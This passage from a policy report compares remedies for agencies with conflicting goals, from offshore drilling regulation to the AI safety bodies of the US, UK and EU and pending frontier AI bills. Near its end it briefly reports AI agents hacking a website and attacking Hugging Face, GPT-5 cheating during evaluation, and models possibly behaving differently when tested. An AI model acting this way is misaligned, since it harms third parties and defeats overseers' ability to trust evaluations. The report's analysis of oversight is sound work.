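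Leasing and safety shared one division, and Carrigan accepts that their goals conflicted. But their tasks depended on each other, because the same environmental study could inform both whether to lease an area and how to regulate drilling there. He argues that the division favored oil development largely because politicians and the public did. More generally, he argues that one agency can be better than two when tasks need close coordination, even if their goals conflict.

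Salazar's plan supports the point about coordination. The revenue office could move "largely intact", so it was the easiest to separate, but moving it probably did the least for safety. Leasing and safety had the most serious conflict but also the greatest need to work together. The plan described them as "tightly interconnected", and separating them took until October 2011.

The record of the separate safety bureau suggests that independence from leasing was not enough. The bureau inherited 1997 rules on oil spill response plans and began trying to update them soon after its creation in 2011. According to GAO's November 2026 audit, *Offshore Oil and Gas*, the update was still stalled within Interior in May 2026. The bureau had also met its annual target for an important type of unannounced spill exercise only once in seven years. The reasons its officials gave included different priorities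 and fewer staff. Interior did adopt stricter rules on well control and blowout prevention after 2010, but the disaster itself may have prompted them more than the new structure did.

Interior has now reversed half of the breakup, though revenue collection remains separate. In April 2026 it announced that it would merge the leasing and safety bureaus, which would speed up permits (Associated Press, 2026). Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on July 10.

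Interior's official reasons resemble Carrigan's argument. The department's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* mentions better coordination and less duplication. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, also claims that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies rather than the organization of the MMS. The order leaves out an important recommendation from those reviews. Interior's own reviews and an independent commission both called for separating safety oversight from lease sales, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, cites a 2011 investigation that found combining them caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals".

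Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight. Walter Cruickshank, who regulated offshore energy for many years, thinks the new agency could still focus on safety if Interior designs it well. Staffing may matter as much as design. Burgum has said he wants more inspectors, but the administration proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent. Democrats in Congress have asked GAO to investigate the merger.

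It is too early to tell how the merger has affected safety. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on safety inspections. In August the agency proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The Department of the Interior said the changes would modernize the rules while keeping strong safety oversight. Anchondo (2026), in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, called them the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back safety requirements there. The first attempt came while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus, so the merger can't have started the effort. Later that month the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton, an oilfield services company, according to *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson,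 2026). The move doesn't show that he favored the industry, and career concerns of this kind would also affect the head of a separate safety bureau.

### Ranking the goals

A legislature that wants to keep related tasks together can rank the goals instead, as Congress did when it put safety first for the FAA. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009), Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal used computer simulations to study organizations with many goals. When the goals were only weakly related, people in the simulated organizations could rarely find a change that improved performance on every goal, so the organizations got stuck near the status quo. The problem was worse when one person's choices affected another's results.

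An agency that accepts only changes that harm none of its goals will reject more changes as it takes on more goals. Suppose a change is equally likely to help or harm each goal, and its effect on one goal is independent of its effect on the others. The chance that it harms none of them is 50 percent with one goal, 25 percent with two, and about 3 percent with five, so an agency with five goals would reject almost every change.

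Ethiraj and Levinthal found that an organization can handle this problem in three ways. It can pursue only some of its goals, assign different goals to different units, or pursue goals one after another. Incomplete instructions can therefore work better than complete ones when people can't calculate the best overall plan. This supports giving staff clear priorities, but it doesn't guarantee that those priorities will include the hard-to-measure goals. An agency that pursues its goals one at a time might also neglect safety until after an accident.

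Strictly ranking an agency's goals isn't practical either. If the FAA always put safety ahead of everything else, it would have to ground every flight, because every flight carries some risk. A legislature can instead set a minimum standard for the neglected goal and let the agency pursue its other goals once it has met that standard, but somebody still has to decide whether it has.

### Taking the decision back, or ordering better information

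Congress sometimes protects a neglected goal by making the decision itself. The Forest Service had set aside some land as wilderness, but it opened more of that land to logging as timber became more valuable. In the Wilderness Act of 1964, Congress took away land agencies' power to create or abolish wilderness areas, which removed the temptation to trade wilderness for timber on that land. Any change to the wilderness system now requires an act of Congress, and Congress has passed dozens of them. Biber thinks this remedy has limited use because legislatures delegate decisions to save themselves time.

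Congress can also leave the decision to the agency but require it to collect information on the neglected goal. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the effects of any major action that would significantly affect the environment. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full studies and 50,000 shorter ones a year. In the multitask model, better information about a neglected goal lets the principal reward work on that goal directly and reward competing work more strongly, with less fear that it will displace work on the goal.

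Biber thinks the law's most important effect may have been on hiring. Agencies full of engineers and foresters needed biologists to write the studies, and the biologists brought different ideas about what the agency was for. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had a reputation for building projects with little regard for the environment, hired many environmental specialists and won praise from academics for changing how it made decisions. But even favorable academic research left it unclear whether the Corps did less environmental damage as a result. Some agencies kept the new staff away from important decisions or paid consultants to write the studies. Others began a study only after committing to a project.

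Researchers can't easily measure the law's overall effect because it applied to every federal agency at once, leaving no comparison group. Biber concludes that it often produced small improvements that required little of the agency, and that it worked better when courts, Congress or the public pressured the agency. Without that pressure, an agency can treat a requirement to produce information as one more measurable task and complete it by filing a thick report.

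### Letting another agency comment

An agency may not want to measure a goal that gets in its way, but another agency may be eager to do so. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams, used to prioritize approving licenses quickly. In 1986 Congress required it to take comments from fish and wildlife agencies more seriously.

The legal scholars J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, whose work Biber describes, found that FERC then attached more environmental conditions to its licenses, and that the increase was associated with more participation by wildlife agencies. They left lawsuits out of their statistical analysis, so courts may have caused some of the change.

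FERC could still ignore the comments, and would have more reason to do so when a condition was expensive. Commenting agencies may also become less critical, because an agency that expects to be ignored has little reason to antagonize others. Biber cites evidence that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoided harsh criticism of other agencies' environmental studies. Agencies that reviewed each other's water projects soon reached compromises that hid their main disagreements.

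### Giving another agency a veto

A veto makes the second agency harder to ignore. Biber compares two examples, which differ mainly in who enforces them.

The first is White House review of regulations. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to send important draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), where staff assess whether the benefits justify the costs. Agencies such as the EPA exist to reduce pollution, so their neglected goal is limiting the cost of their rules to the economy. Under Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the office had no formal veto, but it could delay rules, and it reviewed every agency's budget request. In 1983 its officials couldn't name any rule that an agency had issued after the office disapproved it, though by 1986 they could name six.

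Under Bill Clinton, almost half of the rules that went through review changed as a result, including nearly 90 percent of the EPA's rules from 1998 to 2000. Agencies also hired their own economists to prepare for the reviews. These changes show that the office had power, but not that the rules improved. Critics argued that under Reagan and Bush it wanted less regulation rather than more efficient regulation, and it usually exempted deregulatory rules from close review. A veto protects the goal that the overseer cares about, which may not be the official one.

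This kind of veto also depends on the president's interest. In 2000, under Clinton, reviewers examined only about a quarter as many rules as in 1992. The Council on Environmental Quality, another White House body, was supposed to improve the whole government's environmental performance but had little effect, because presidents didn't make it a priority. The EPA had great difficulty making the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, obey pollution laws. Government agencies rarely sue each other, so a superior usually has to settle their disputes.

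The Endangered Species Act gets around this problem by letting citizens sue. An agency planning a project that might harm a protected species must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service on whether the project would threaten the species' survival. If the Service concludes that it would, the agency can technically go ahead, but anyone can then ask a court to stop it, and the court almost always will. In 1978 the Supreme Court blocked the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was nearly complete and had cost more than $100 million, to protect a small fish. Lawsuits over the spotted owl later helped force the Forest Service to reduce logging.

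Vetoes are rare. A study of more than 73,000 consultations over five years found about 130 opinions that a project would threaten a species, and only 18 canceled projects. This might mean the law had little effect, or that agencies changed their plans early to avoid a negative opinion. Biber finds some evidence of both. Wildlife officials under political pressure tended to understate harm and ask for small changes, but agencies also adjusted their plans once they knew what the officials were likely to conclude. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of how well a veto works.

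The main drawback of outside checks is delay. When the Port of Oakland wanted to expand, years of environmental reviews and lawsuits failed to settle how it could dredge San Francisco Bay. Several agencies could block the project, and each cared about a single goal, so none of them had to weigh the value of a better port. With too many vetoes, the agency's main job can become the neglected goal instead.

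### What the overseer can't see

Vetoes can create their own multitask problem. In *Regulatory Quality under Imperfect Oversight* (2007), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Matthew Stephenson model an agency that can improve a regulation through several kinds of effort, while an overseer with a veto can observe only some of them. In their model, oversight can improve the regulation, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can see and too little into what the overseer can't.

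Suppose an agency can improve a rule by writing a detailed cost-benefit study, which the overseer can read, or by testing the rule in the field, which the overseer can't judge. Each unit of effort on either one raises the rule's quality by one unit. Left alone, the agency puts one unit into each, so the rule's quality is 2. Suppose the overseer then approves only rules with a quality of at least 2.25. More field testing won't help, because the overseer can't tell that it happened, so the agency has to put more effort into the study. If each extra unit of study displaces half a unit of testing, as in the earlier examples, the agency must increase the study to 1.5 and cut testing to 0.75 to reach 2.25.

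The veto has improved the rule, but an equal increase in both kinds of effort would have achieved the same quality at a lower cost. If field testing mattered more than twice as much as the study, the same shift would make the rule worse. The agency in this example is willing to show its field tests, so more disclosure won't fix the problem unless the overseer also has enough expertise to evaluate them.

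### Rival advocates

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole offer a different reason to separate conflicting goals. They study how to motivate people to look for evidence when a principal can reward them only for the decision that follows. If someone looks for evidence on both sides and finds good arguments for each, the decision, and therefore their reward, may be the same as if they had found nothing.

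In a simple example, an official is deciding whether to change the current limits on offshore drilling in one area. One investigation could find evidence for looser limits and another could find evidence for stricter ones. Each costs 1 and has a 25 percent chance of success. If only one succeeds, the official follows that evidence. If both or neither succeed, the limits stay as they are.

A single investigator who is rewarded whenever the limits change has a 25 percent chance of earning the reward by investigating one side and a 37.5 percent chance by investigating both. The second investigation costs 1 and adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 8 to make it worthwhile. Expected pay is then 3, although the two investigations together cost 2. With two advocates, each rewarded only if their own side wins, investigating raises an advocate's chance of a reward from zero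 to 18.75 percent. A reward of about 5.33 is enough, and total expected pay is 2. If each investigation had a 50 percent chance of success, the second would not raise a single investigator's chance of a reward, so no reward of this kind would make it worthwhile.

This argument favors separate promotion and safety offices even if one person could do both jobs. It also explains why bias in a wildlife agency's comments on a dam may be useful. But advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, so the system relies on their opponents to find it and on a neutral official to decide. It works badly if one side has far more money and staff, or if the official already favors one side. Splitting the MMS, for example, created separate advocates for leasing and safety, but both answered to the same Interior Secretary.

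### Choosing among the remedies

The best remedy depends on why an agency neglects the goal. Better measurement helps if Congress wants the goal but can't observe progress toward it, while splitting the agency helps more if its staff resist the goal. Some remedies can also work together. For example, a wildlife agency's comments carry more weight when citizens can use them in court.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs | When it fails |
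|---|---|---|---|
| Split the agency | One mission taking another's staff and money | Duplication and weaker coordination | The tasks depend on each other, or both agencies face the same political pressure |
| Rank the goals | Confusion about priorities | Less attention to lower-ranked goals | Staff still have to decide how much safety is enough |
| Let the principal decide | The agency's bias in a particular decision | Legislators' time | There are too many decisions |
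| Order better measurement | Lack of information about the neglected goal | Studies and specialist staff | The agency has already made up its mind |
| Let another agency comment | The agency's reluctance to look for bad news | Staff time and conflict between agencies | The agency ignores the comments, or critics soften them |
| Give the White House a veto | The agency's freedom to ignore criticism | Delay and the president's attention | The president has other priorities |
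| Give another agency a veto that citizens can enforce | Dependence on superiors to enforce the goal | Delay and lawsuits | Officials avoid issuing negative opinions |
| Use rival advocates | Weak incentives to look for evidence on both sides | Two staffs, each with a reason to hide evidence | One side is much weaker, or the judge is biased |

None of these remedies does much if the principal wants the agency to neglect the goal. Citizen lawsuits help most in that case, because they can force an agency to obey a law that the politicians currently overseeing it dislike. But Congress can change the law. After the Supreme Court stopped the Tellico Dam, Congress added an exemption for it to a spending bill.

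## Which public bodies both promote AI and check its risks, and how are they judged?

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most capable AI systems, called *frontier models*, for serious dangers, such as helping people make weapons or break into computer networks. All three belong to larger organizations that must also help the AI industry grow. In 2025, the American and British governments removed "Safety" from the names of their bodies.

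### The Commerce Department and CAISI

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. The department has a legal duty under the U.S. Code to "foster, promote, and develop" commerce at home and abroad. In March 2025 President Trump set up an office there to help companies that plan to invest more than $1 billion. In July he ordered the department to create a program for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. But the department also decides whether to license exports of advanced chips. It therefore has to help the chipmaker Nvidia export its products while also restricting those exports. Carrigan associated this kind of conflict over a target with poor performance.

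The government also has a financial interest in the industry. In August 2025 it took a stake of nearly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, through the Commerce Department. This conflict is weaker than the one at the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from the companies it regulated, because Intel doesn't develop the models that CAISI tests.

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Commerce Department renamed it in 2025 (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change that June. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

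The new center kept much of the old one's technical work. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and to test models for demonstrable risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries, to help American standards dominate abroad, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. CAISI therefore has its own promotion duties as well as its parent's.

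No statute established the center. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as an entity within the Commerce Department that Secretary Lutnick created and Congress would have to codify. The Secretary can therefore choose or replace its director and rewrite its tasks without asking Congress. Lutnick placed the center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness.

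Its budget has been small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute for the 2024 fiscal year. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and move it out of NIST, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The center would leave an institute that exists to promote innovation but stay in the Commerce Department, which has the same purpose. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its director, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide to the draft by the law firm DLA Piper. A House Science Committee (2026) text from the same month would instead create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", also under Commerce.

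The administration became more interested in AI risk during 2026. Bullock dates the shift to April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that by December the administration was in effect deciding which models companies could release. They also report that a White House task force on superintelligence had given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

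At least some members of Congress found the standards for these decisions unclear. In a letter that August, the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) asked the administration what public process and standards it used to decide that a model was risky enough to restrict. The office asked about limits on development, release, export and access by foreign nationals, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Without a published standard, Congress can't tell whether the government has held back the right models, even though it can count them.

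### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle's department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but he also presented the decision as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". In the same announcement, the department disclosed a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

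Lutnick criticized the old institute's purpose, whereas Kyle described a narrower version of the same job. Both still justified the work on grounds of "security", or national security, which leaves room for a great deal of safety work. The British institute, for example, still studies whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and in July 2025 it announced a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

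The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began without a statute of its own, and developers have voluntarily let it test their models. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its director is a civil servant, and British law requires civil servants to be recruited on merit through open competition. Ministers therefore have less say over who runs it than the US Secretary of Commerce has at CAISI, but they decide the department's priorities and can rename the institute, as Kyle did.

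The parent department's job is to make Britain richer through technology. In January 2025 the government accepted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford. One was to expand the public computing capacity available for AI research twentyfold by 2030. Another would make every regulator publish a yearly report on how it had enabled AI-driven growth, with figures such as how long it takes to issue guidance and decide on licenses. Regulators would then be measured on promoting industry even when that isn't their main job. The recommendation doesn't cover the institute, because it isn't a regulator.

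### The European Commission's AI Office

The European AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three. The Commission, the EU's executive, established it by a decision in January 2024. Under the EU's AI Act of the same year, the Commission uses the office to supervise the developers of general-purpose AI models. A model counts as posing a *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

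The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025 and the power to enforce them a year later. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, so the office doesn't depend entirely on its own staff to notice one.

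CAISI and the British institute mainly test models and leave most promotion to other parts of their departments. The AI Office does both. Under the 2024 decision, it must help European companies develop and use trustworthy AI as well as enforce the rules. It has one unit for AI safety and another for regulation and compliance, while others work on research, innovation and uses of AI that benefit society. In 2025 the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, but that figure covers all of these jobs, so it gives little indication of how many people check models.

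The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, which supplies its budget and staff positions. The Commission appoints the office's head like any other senior official. The official who enforces the rules therefore answers to the same commissioner as the officials who subsidize European AI.

The Commission did not rename the office, but Europe's priorities moved in the same direction as those of other governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how international meetings on AI shifted from safety and governance to "sovereignty, investment, and adoption". In April 2025, the Commission published a plan to make Europe an "AI continent". It promised at least 13 "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories". The Commission also wanted to triple the EU's data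 center capacity within five to seven years.

### What officials count

The table shows some of the main measures these organizations have published. Most of the measures for industry promotion have a number and a date, while the measures for safety are mostly records of work done.

| Organization | Measures of industry promotion | Measures of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department and CAISI | Dollar value of exports and investment the department helped bring about | Evaluations and guidelines published |
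| UK technology department and AI Security Institute | Twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030; at least 6 gigawatts of data center capacity for AI by 2030 | More than 30 models tested by December 2025; research published |
| European Commission and AI Office | 75 percent of businesses using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030; number of AI factories and gigafactories | Legal deadlines met; a review of the office due by August 2028 |

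Tests and guidelines are outputs, and the harm they prevent is the outcome. Neither Lutnick's announcement nor Kyle's set a target for either. The AI Act sets deadlines for some of the Commission's tasks, but no targets for how many models the AI Office should examine or how much it should reduce the risk. The 2028 review must consider whether the office has enough powers and resources, but the Commission will be reviewing its own office.

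A target for reducing risk would need an agreed way to measure risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, points out that some of the evaluation methods the plan relies on don't exist yet. Aircraft inspection has the same problem, but aviation at least has decades of accident records from which to estimate how often disasters occur.

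Even the number of evaluations is an ambiguous measure of safety work. In September 2025, CAISI published a study of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they trailed American models in performance and cost, and that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. These findings are useful for safety, but they also help American companies sell their products. In a count of completed evaluations, the study would carry the same weight as a test that led an American developer to delay a release.

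The measures of AI promotion also have faults. The EU's 75 percent target counts businesses that use cloud computing but no AI. A better measure is the share of businesses that use AI, which the EU's statistical office found had risen from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. That share, however, depends far more on what companies around the world are selling than on the AI Office's work. Data centers are easy to count, but they would often have been built without a minister's help. These measures are plentiful and look precise, but they are noisy or distorted guides to what officials achieved.

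### Three bills, one department

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how much the regulator can demand.

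The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July as a "national, risk-based framework" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

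The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how such a system would work. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security. (Most under secretaries in US departments need the Senate's approval, but the text doesn't require it for this one.) The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that developers must publish;
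- licensing rules for *independent verification organizations*, private bodies that assess developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter.

The main duties would fall on companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. To count as a "large" developer, a company would also need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it was following the framework. A licensed verifier would also assess "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

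The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced *catastrophic risk* to an acceptable level. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the likelihood and size of both.

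The text gives no formula for this comparison, but a simple one would weigh expected harm against expected benefits. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the model passes. If a more cautious assessor puts the chance at 3 percent, the expected harm is $15 billion and the model fails. If the estimate of its benefits then rises to $20 billion, it passes again. The safety standard therefore depends on a forecast of the commercial and social benefits that Commerce exists to promote.

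The July text includes more careful provisions on verifiers' incentives. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their license if a model they had verified turned out not to meet the standard. They could keep the license by showing that they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives them a good reason to document problems.

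Congress could judge the regulator's work partly by whether its rules came out on time. The Under Secretary would also have to review the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, and publish each decision with reasons. But the Under Secretary could only raise those thresholds. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator could not lower the computing threshold to cover them.

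The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the July bill, lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and a power to issue emergency orders. It also describes a yearly GAO report to Congress on the market for verifiers. Using an outside auditor is an advantage because Commerce wouldn't be evaluating itself. But the report would mainly show whether there were enough verifiers and how well they competed, not whether models had become safer.

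Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff introduced it on December 3 with a news release, carried by Targeted News Service, in which he promised oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. Independent verifiers would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Licensing would also produce figures that the present arrangement doesn't, such as the number of applications and how many days the regulator took to decide them, like the FDA's review times.

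The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In November they published an outline that included mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. Jacobs said at the time that "no industry gets to police itself", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy emphasized clear rules for companies and an outside check on their work.

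Under the December draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people.

CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing them. It could require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers conflict with industry promotion more directly than anything else in the three bills, because CAISI would be doing its job by slowing an industry that the rest of the department was trying to speed up. Whether CAISI would use them may depend on which results Congress and the Secretary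 ask about.

The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft would also need the most government staff, since federal employees would do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the effectiveness of pre-release testing under OpenAI's plan would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases, and the same applies to this draft. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That would require Congress to fund enough evaluators as well as authorize them.

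## Would measures of industry promotion crowd out AI safety work?

The multitask model predicts that a body judged on the growth of the AI industry will neglect safety work if four conditions hold:

- safety is harder to measure than growth;
- the two compete for the same staff or decisions;
- budgets or careers depend on measured growth;
- the staff have no strong safety mission of their own.

There is good evidence that safety is harder to measure than industry promotion. The evidence that budgets or careers depend on growth figures is much weaker, and without that link the model gives no reason to expect safety work to be crowded out. Nobody seems to have tested the model on an AI body, so applying it to CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute or the European AI Office means reasoning from the theory, from other kinds of agency, and from about a year of news reports, most of them about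 CAISI.

### Ten quiet years

AI safety work is meant to prevent disasters, which are rare. Suppose a good agency would hold the risk of an AI disaster to 1 percent a year, while a poor one would let it reach 2 percent. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. If the years are independent, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, under the good agency and 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent, under the poor one.

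| Yearly risk | Chance of 4 quiet years | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 36% |

If someone starts out thinking that the agency is equally likely to be good or poor, then after ten quiet years they should put the chance that it is good at 0.90/(0.90 + 0.82), or about 53 percent, an increase of three percentage points. They would need about 290 quiet years to become 95 percent sure that it is good.

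A disaster is more informative, but it isn't conclusive. An observer who sees exactly one in ten years should be about 65 percent confident that the agency is the poor one. If the observer blames the officials, there is about a one-in-three chance that they were good but unlucky. Someone who runs the poor agency for four years has a 92 percent chance of leaving before any disaster occurs.

The difference between the two agencies is still worth a lot. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, cutting the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent saves $5 billion a year on average, which is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. But officials who achieve this can't show that they did. In the career model, officials get credit for a result only to the extent that it is evidence of their ability, and a year without a disaster is almost no evidence. A minister who promises new data centers can point to the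 ones that get built.

Smaller incidents would make a better measure because they are more common. If a good agency allowed about 10 a year and a poor one about 20, a single year's count would correctly show whether an agency was good or poor about nine times in ten. AI systems caused several incidents of this kind in 2026. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Other OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board.

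The public learned about the German incident only in September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet. A count of known incidents therefore depends partly on how candid companies are, so a regulator that persuaded them to report more would at first seem to be doing worse.

### How far do evaluations measure risk?

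Because outcomes provide so little information, an AI safety body has to rely mainly on tests of the models. One of the best-known measures is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that added much longer tasks. The report's full title includes the claim that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

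Scoring a task by human working time requires paying people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget, and it doesn't include writing the tasks or testing models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that some models are measured late or not at all because of limited capacity.

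The measurements also capture the trend in time horizons more reliably than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and one possible systematic error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a model with a reported horizon of 10 hours might have a true horizon as short as about 4 hours or as long as 23.

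Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. A ranking is enough for a regulator to choose which of two models to examine first, but not to decide whether either is safe to release.

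These are mostly problems of noise and scale, which more money could reduce, but distortion is harder to fix. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. METR's November report included some tasks that call for judgment, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

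Models can also perform very differently on tests than in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that influential forecasts are too aggressive. That doesn't follow for every kind of risk, because a criminal may need a model to succeed only once in a hundred attempts. A regulator that used only one set of figures would judge the same model's abilities very differently depending on which set it chose.

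Even a perfect test of a model's capability would not measure its risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work, and whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning found that it had cheated many times, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist to be more confident that the results weren't misleading.

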